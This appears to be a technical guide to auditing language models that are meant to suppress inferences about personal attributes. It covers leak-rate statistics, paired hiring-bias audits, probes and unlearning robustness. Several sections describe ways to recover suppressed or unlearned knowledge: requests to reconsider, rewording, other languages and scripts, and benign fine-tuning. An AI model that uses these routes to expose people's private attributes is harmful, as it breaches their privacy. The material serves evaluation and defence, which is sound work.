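Suppose a developer asks the model 300 times where a comment's writer lives, and it never gives the location away. If the true leak rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the probability of this result is (1 − *p*)<sup>300</sup>. That equals 5% when

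*p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/300</sup> ≈ 0.01

If none of 300 trials leaks, the developer can be 95% confident that the leak rate is below about 1%. Scholten and colleagues give a formula that also works when some trials leak. With that formula, one leak in 300 trials raises the limit to about 1.6%. Lowering the limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials without a leak.

A 1% leak rate may still be too high. Someone who can ask 100 times has a 63% chance (1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>) of getting at least one leak.

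The meaning of these numbers depends on what the developer counts as a trial. Asking about one comment 300 times with the randomness turned off mostly repeats a single trial. With the randomness on, the result applies only to that comment. Asking once about each of 300 comments estimates the average rate across comments, but an average of 1% could mean that every writer has a 1% risk each time or that the model exposes one writer in 100 every time.

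In *Leak@k*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025) measured how leaks build up over repeated samples. They used several methods to make a small Llama model forget some of TOFU's invented authors, and drew 200 answers to each question. From these they estimated how often at least one of *k* answers would reveal the forgotten fact:

| Model | 1 answer | 8 answers | 128 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 28.8% | 63.5% | 88.6% |
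| Negative preference optimisation | 20.6% | 47.6% | 74.5% |
| RULE | 0.1% | 0.6% | 4.1% |
| Retrained without the authors | 16.9% | 38.0% | 62.2% |

Negative preference optimisation, a common method, trains a model away from the answers it should forget. RULE, the researchers' own method, repeatedly samples from the model during training and adds any leaked answers to the material the model should forget.

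If every question had leaked 20.6% of the time, eight answers per question would have exposed the facts on 84% of the questions. The actual figure was 47.6%, so some questions leaked much more often than others. A developer should therefore report the worst cases as well as the average.

The retrained model had never seen the authors, so its "leaks" were guesses that the scoring method accepted. In a similar test on news articles, one question was which number would replace 666 on the bus route to the Polish town of Hel. Models that had supposedly forgotten the article gave the right number, 669, at least once in 64 attempts, but so did a model retrained without it. Lucky guesses are even more likely for attributes with few possible values, such as gender. To account for them, the developer can ask the same questions about texts with the cue removed.

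Sampling settings also affect how many leaks a test finds. Many systems choose only from the most probable tokens, up to a total probability called top-p. Drawing more answers substantially increased the leaks about TOFU's authors with top-p at 1, but hardly increased them with top-p at 0.2. A test that always takes the most probable token could miss leaks that ordinary users would see.

### How many pairs to compare

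Testing whether a model uses an attribute can take far more data. Suppose a model accepts about half of all applicants and a developer wants to detect a gap of 1 percentage point between two groups. The usual aim is 80% power, which means that the test would find a real gap of this size 80% of the time. With different applicants in each group, the number needed per group is

*n* ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 / 0.01² ≈ 39,000

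Here 1.96 corresponds to the conventional 5% significance level, 0.84 to the 80% power, and 0.25 is the variance of a decision that is "yes" half the time.

Paired tests need much less data because everything except the cue stays the same. Only the pairs in which the decision changes provide evidence of a gap. If this happens in 5% of pairs, the number of pairs needed is

*N* ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.05 / 0.01² ≈ 3,900

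About 195 of these pairs would then have different decisions. With a gap of 1 point, about 117 would favour one group and 78 the other. The difference of 39 is 2.8 times its standard error of about 14 (√195).

A gap may remain even when the measured difference isn't statistically significant. In the Bank of England's study, Gemma approved the two sets of names at almost the same rate, but the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about 0.5 points in favour of Black names to 0.75 points in favour of White ones. That rules out a large gap, but a big lender might still care about half a point. The developer should decide in advance how large a gap would be acceptable, then collect enough pairs to show that the whole interval lies within that limit.

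### An audit of 14 models

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, a June 2026 audit, used 6,006 real advertisements for entry-level jobs in the United States. For each job, the researchers created four pairs of fictional applicants with the same education, work history, age and gender. One applicant in each pair had a name typical of Black Americans and the other a name typical of White Americans. Fourteen models each judged all 24,024 pairs, reading one application at a time and answering "yes" or "no" on whether the applicant should get a phone interview. The audit was large enough to detect gaps between the two groups of roughly 0.3 to 0.7 points, depending on the model.

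These are the results for half of the models. A positive gap means that the model favoured White names.

| Model | Released | Accepted | Gap (points) | Pairs where only the White name was accepted | Pairs where only the Black name was accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | May 2023 | 91% | +2.12 | 953 | 443 |
| GPT-4o mini | July 2024 | 48% | −0.61 | 381 | 527 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | July 2024 | 42% | −3.01 | 1,460 | 2,183 |
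| GPT-oss-120b | August 2025 | 13% | −0.16 | 1,382 | 1,421 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | March 2026 | 78% | −0.14 | 871 | 904 |
| Gemma 4 31B | March 2026 | 53% | −0.67 | 193 | 354 |
| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | 65% | −1.60 | 511 | 895 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo was the only model that significantly favoured White names. Its gap was slightly larger than the 1.6 points that an earlier field experiment found among human recruiters at 108 large American companies. Of the 13 models released in 2024 or later, nine significantly favoured Black names and four showed no significant gap. The gaps for two of the nine, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast, were no longer significant after correcting for the number of models tested.

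The gender results followed a similar pattern. GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured men by 1.92 points. Ten of the 12 later models tested favoured women, by 0.18 to 5.80 points, and the other two showed no significant gap.

The reversal depends on a single model from 2023, so it is weak evidence about other models from that year. The task matters too, since Gerszberg and colleagues found that a group of older models, including GPT-3.5, was more likely to hire women. But the audit is a good reason for developers to test for bias in both directions and to repeat the test for each new version. A fixed correction that raised the scores of Black applicants might have helped with GPT-3.5 Turbo but would have widened the gap in most of its successors.

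An average gap near zero can also hide many changed decisions. GPT-oss-120b decided differently in 2,803 pairs (11.7%), but these were split almost evenly between the two groups. Some of the changes may have been noise, since models can give different answers to identical résumés even with the randomness turned off. Or the model may have favoured Black names for some jobs and White names for others, which would not meet the definition of completeness. Running each application twice under the same name would show how much is noise, and comparing different kinds of job might reveal preferences that cancel out.

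### Good practice with probes

LEACE guarantees that linear probes will fail on the data used to fit it, so testing them on that data doesn't show whether they would also fail on new people. A developer should fit the eraser on one group of people, train the probe on a second and test it on a third. The third group has to be reasonably large. With 200 people, half of them women, a probe for gender that scores 52% has a margin of error of about 7 points, so its true accuracy could be as high as 59%.

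The probe should also be new. Fel and colleagues trained models to avoid unwanted behaviour, using probes on the models' own activations as part of the training signal. In some of these experiments, the original probe became much less accurate, but a linear probe trained afterwards could still read the concept. Training can move a concept to a different direction, remove it from the layer or leave it in a form that only a nonlinear probe can read. The old probe may fail in all three cases, so its failure alone doesn't show which one happened. New probes should be trained on the later layers too, in case the model reconstructs the attribute there.

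Using several kinds of nonlinear probe reduces the risk of missing information that remains. Simai and colleagues searched for the strongest probe for their main results, then tested the erased activations with three others: a smaller neural network, a support vector machine and a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels each person according to the most similar people in the training data. On the biographies, these three identified gender 54.3% to 56.8% of the time, compared with 53.7% for always guessing the more common gender. On one set of tweets, the neural network was about 3 points better than guessing the more common group, while the nearest-neighbour classifier was 7 points better. Accuracy well above 50% doesn't necessarily indicate a leak, because one group may be more common. On another set of tweets, the probes scored about 64%, but always guessing the more common group would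 score 63.1%.

Probes should also test for the attribute among people with the same task outcome, such as nurses, because conditional leakage shows up there. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) uses a separate probe for each outcome and finds that low linear leakage overall doesn't generally mean low leakage within each outcome. He and colleagues recommend reporting each outcome's result separately, since an average could hide a leak that affects only nurses.

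A proof of linear erasure, such as the one in *LEACE*, covers every linear probe, including those nobody has thought to train, so it gives a guarantee that testing individual probes can't. But it doesn't cover later layers, new people, people who share a task outcome, or nonlinear probes. Fel and colleagues found that LEACE can leave information in how the activations vary together, which a probe with squared terms can recover. The proof also doesn't show that the model's decisions have stopped depending on the cue.

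### New cues and other attributes

A model can pass all these tests and still reveal the attribute under conditions the developer didn't try. Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning*, call each way of reaching the same information an "access path". They propose testing the model with the original questions first, then with rewordings and translations, and finally with deliberate attacks. They warn that no amount of testing can certify that the information is gone.

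Most of the evidence on recovery comes from attempts to make models forget specific facts. A suppressed inference is presumably at least as easy to recover, because the model is supposed to keep the facts that support it.

The hardest useful test for cues is to leave out a whole category when building the suppression, then test on that category. Karvonen and Marks did this by taking their race direction from scenarios about people's names and stated race, then testing it on colleges. A developer who suppressed guesses based on "hook turn" could test on tram routes, football clubs and local slang. A test that used only new sentences containing "hook turn" would be much easier to pass.

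The evidence is mixed on whether rewording a question recovers unlearned facts. Skow, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026) tested 25 kinds of paraphrase in *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning*. In one example, an unlearned model gave an author's name a likelihood of 0.827 when the request began "Tell me" and 0.621 when it was a reordered question. However, *Beyond Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026) found that rewording rarely recovered forgotten facts, and results differed from those for the original questions by only −3.7 to +1.6 percentage points.

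A model might also start to rely more on a different attribute. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* reports 160 attempts to reduce bias about race, gender, religion or profession, one at a time, using four methods on ten models with up to 7 billion parameters. The models chose between a stereotyped sentence, one that contradicted the stereotype and an irrelevant one. The score rewarded coherence and an even balance between the first two. It improved significantly for the targeted bias in 20.6% of the attempts, and got significantly worse in 31.5% of the checks on the other three. Some of this worsening was a loss of coherence instead of an increase in bias, and larger models might be less affected. Still, an employer that suppresses inferences about race should repeat the paired test for gender, age, religion and disability.

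### Longer conversations

Asking a model to reconsider can bring back forgotten knowledge. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction*, Pan and Wang (2026) tried to make two models forget hazardous biology, then tested them on four-option multiple-choice questions. One version of Llama 3 8B got 25.4% right, about the same as guessing. When the researchers asked it to reconsider, without saying whether it had been wrong, its accuracy rose to 52.8%. The original model scored 66.9% at first and 65.5% after reconsidering.

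Unrelated conversation had a smaller effect. Another version's accuracy on the biology questions rose from 25.8% to 33.4% after a series of multiple-choice questions about sociology.

RMU, a method that scrambles the activations for the unwanted topic, seemed much more robust, and Llama's accuracy stayed near 27% after it reconsidered. But this version was also unresponsive. It changed its answer only 17.6% of the time when told the answer was wrong, while the original model almost always did. After a conversation about the forgotten topic, the RMU version's score on general-knowledge questions fell from 55% to 23%. A developer who measured only leaks would have ranked this version best.

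A conversation test for suppressed inferences should include follow-up questions that narrow down the answer, such as asking for a country and then a city. Chen and colleagues' steered models often failed this kind of test with photographs.

### Other languages

A method that works in English may do little in other languages. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) describes a Qwen model that had learned the same facts in English, Chinese and Russian. Unlearning them in English reduced its recall score by 93 points in English, but by only 9 in Chinese and 4 in Russian. Lizzo and Heck found that Llama 3 passed their forgetting test in English, Spanish, Italian and romanized Hindi, but failed it in Hindi written in its ordinary script.

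Skow and colleagues tested this more broadly, in 174 combinations of language and script. They trained models on facts in one language, used three methods to remove the facts in that language, and measured how much remained in the others. They set 100% removal at the level of a model that had never learned the facts.

| Method | Other languages with at least 90% removed | Access left in the worst language |
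|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 30.0% | 49.2% |
| GradDiff | 71.1% | 26.2% |
| RMU | 18.0% | 75.4% |

When both the question and the answer were in another language, GradDiff removed 110.5% on average, making the right answers less likely than they were for a model that had never learned them. This suggests that GradDiff damaged the model in those languages, even though it looks like the best method. Skow and colleagues made the comparison fairer by stopping each method at about the same amount of forgetting in the original language. Without this control, a method that turned every answer into gibberish could have scored best.

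*Knowledge Beyond Language* (2026) also found facts that a model no longer gave in one language but still gave in languages left out of the unlearning. *Beyond Cross-Lingual Transfer* recommends testing with the question and answer in the same language. Forcing a model to answer in a different language from the question usually revealed less, probably because switching languages is harder.

### Later fine-tuning

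If other people can fine-tune a model, they may undo the suppression without meaning to. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) studied how this happens. They made a Llama 2 model forget the names of some of TOFU's authors, then trained it further on one of two harmless sets of questions. One set was about other facts concerning the same authors, such as where they were born. The other was about the names of different authors, with questions in the same form as the forgotten ones.

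The questions with the same form brought back more of the forgotten names than the questions about the same authors did. In one comparison, the questions with the same form restored names after a small number of training steps, while the questions about the same authors restored none. So if a company fine-tuned a model to extract stated home towns from customer comments, the model might also start guessing unstated ones again, because the requests would look similar. Yoon and colleagues reduced the problem by paraphrasing the material in many forms before the unlearning.

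Recovery can peak partway through retraining and then decline, so it is important to test the model at every step. In *Erase or Hide?* (2025), even harmless retraining recovered the target knowledge in most unlearned models. In *Reliable Unlearning Harmful Information in LLMs with Metamorphosis Representation Projection* (2025), most methods reduced accuracy to below 40%, where guessing would give about 35%, but accuracy was back to around 50% after five rounds of training on similar material. The exception was the paper's own method, which projects information out of the activations and stayed below 40%.

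But fine-tuning tests can exaggerate how much of the inference remains. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) warns that the training may teach the model new information instead of uncovering what it already had. For a forgotten fact, researchers can check this by giving the same training to a model that never learned the fact, but no such comparison model exists for a suppressed inference. However, if the fine-tuning examples never mention hook turns or Melbourne, they can't have taught the model the connection between them.

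### Ability and needless refusals

A broken model can pass tests for leaks. In one of Reisizadeh and colleagues' tests on hazardous biology, a model trained with negative preference optimisation got a perfect leak score, but only because it wrote gibberish. When they added "Sorry, I don't know the answer" as an option to the multiple-choice questions, the model chose it more than 90% of the time.

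General-knowledge tests will catch damage this severe, but they will miss a model that has forgotten only what hook turns are. The developer also needs to ask about the cue itself, such as which city is known for hook turns, and to check that the model still answers harmless requests that resemble the forbidden one. By the same arithmetic, if the model answers 300 varied harmless requests without refusing any, the developer can be 95% confident that it refuses fewer than about 1% of such requests.

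### A checklist

1. Write down which attribute the model should suppress, in which tasks, and whether the claim concerns stating, using or representing it. Set the largest acceptable leak rate or gap before testing.
2. Ask for the attribute directly and indirectly, using at least 300 different texts and the same sampling settings as real users. Ask about some of the texts 100 times each, and report the worst cases.
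3. Give the answers, including refusals, to a second model and let it guess the attribute. Compare its accuracy with its accuracy when the original text contained no cue.
4. Run paired tests with enough pairs to detect the smallest gap that matters. Count the changes in each direction, and run identical inputs twice to measure the noise.
5. If the claim is that the model doesn't represent the attribute, train several kinds of new probe on the edited layer and later ones. Test them on new people, both overall and within each task outcome.
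6. Repeat the tests with categories of cue that played no part in developing the method, and run paired tests for other protected attributes.
7. Try follow-up questions, requests to reconsider, long conversations, and other languages and scripts.
8. If anyone else can fine-tune the model, train a copy on harmless examples in the same form as the suppressed requests, and test it at every step.
9. Measure general ability, and ask factual questions about the cues themselves.
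10. Count refusals of harmless requests that resemble the forbidden ones, including medical questions in which the attribute matters.
11. Run the tests again whenever the model, the prompt or the sampling settings change.
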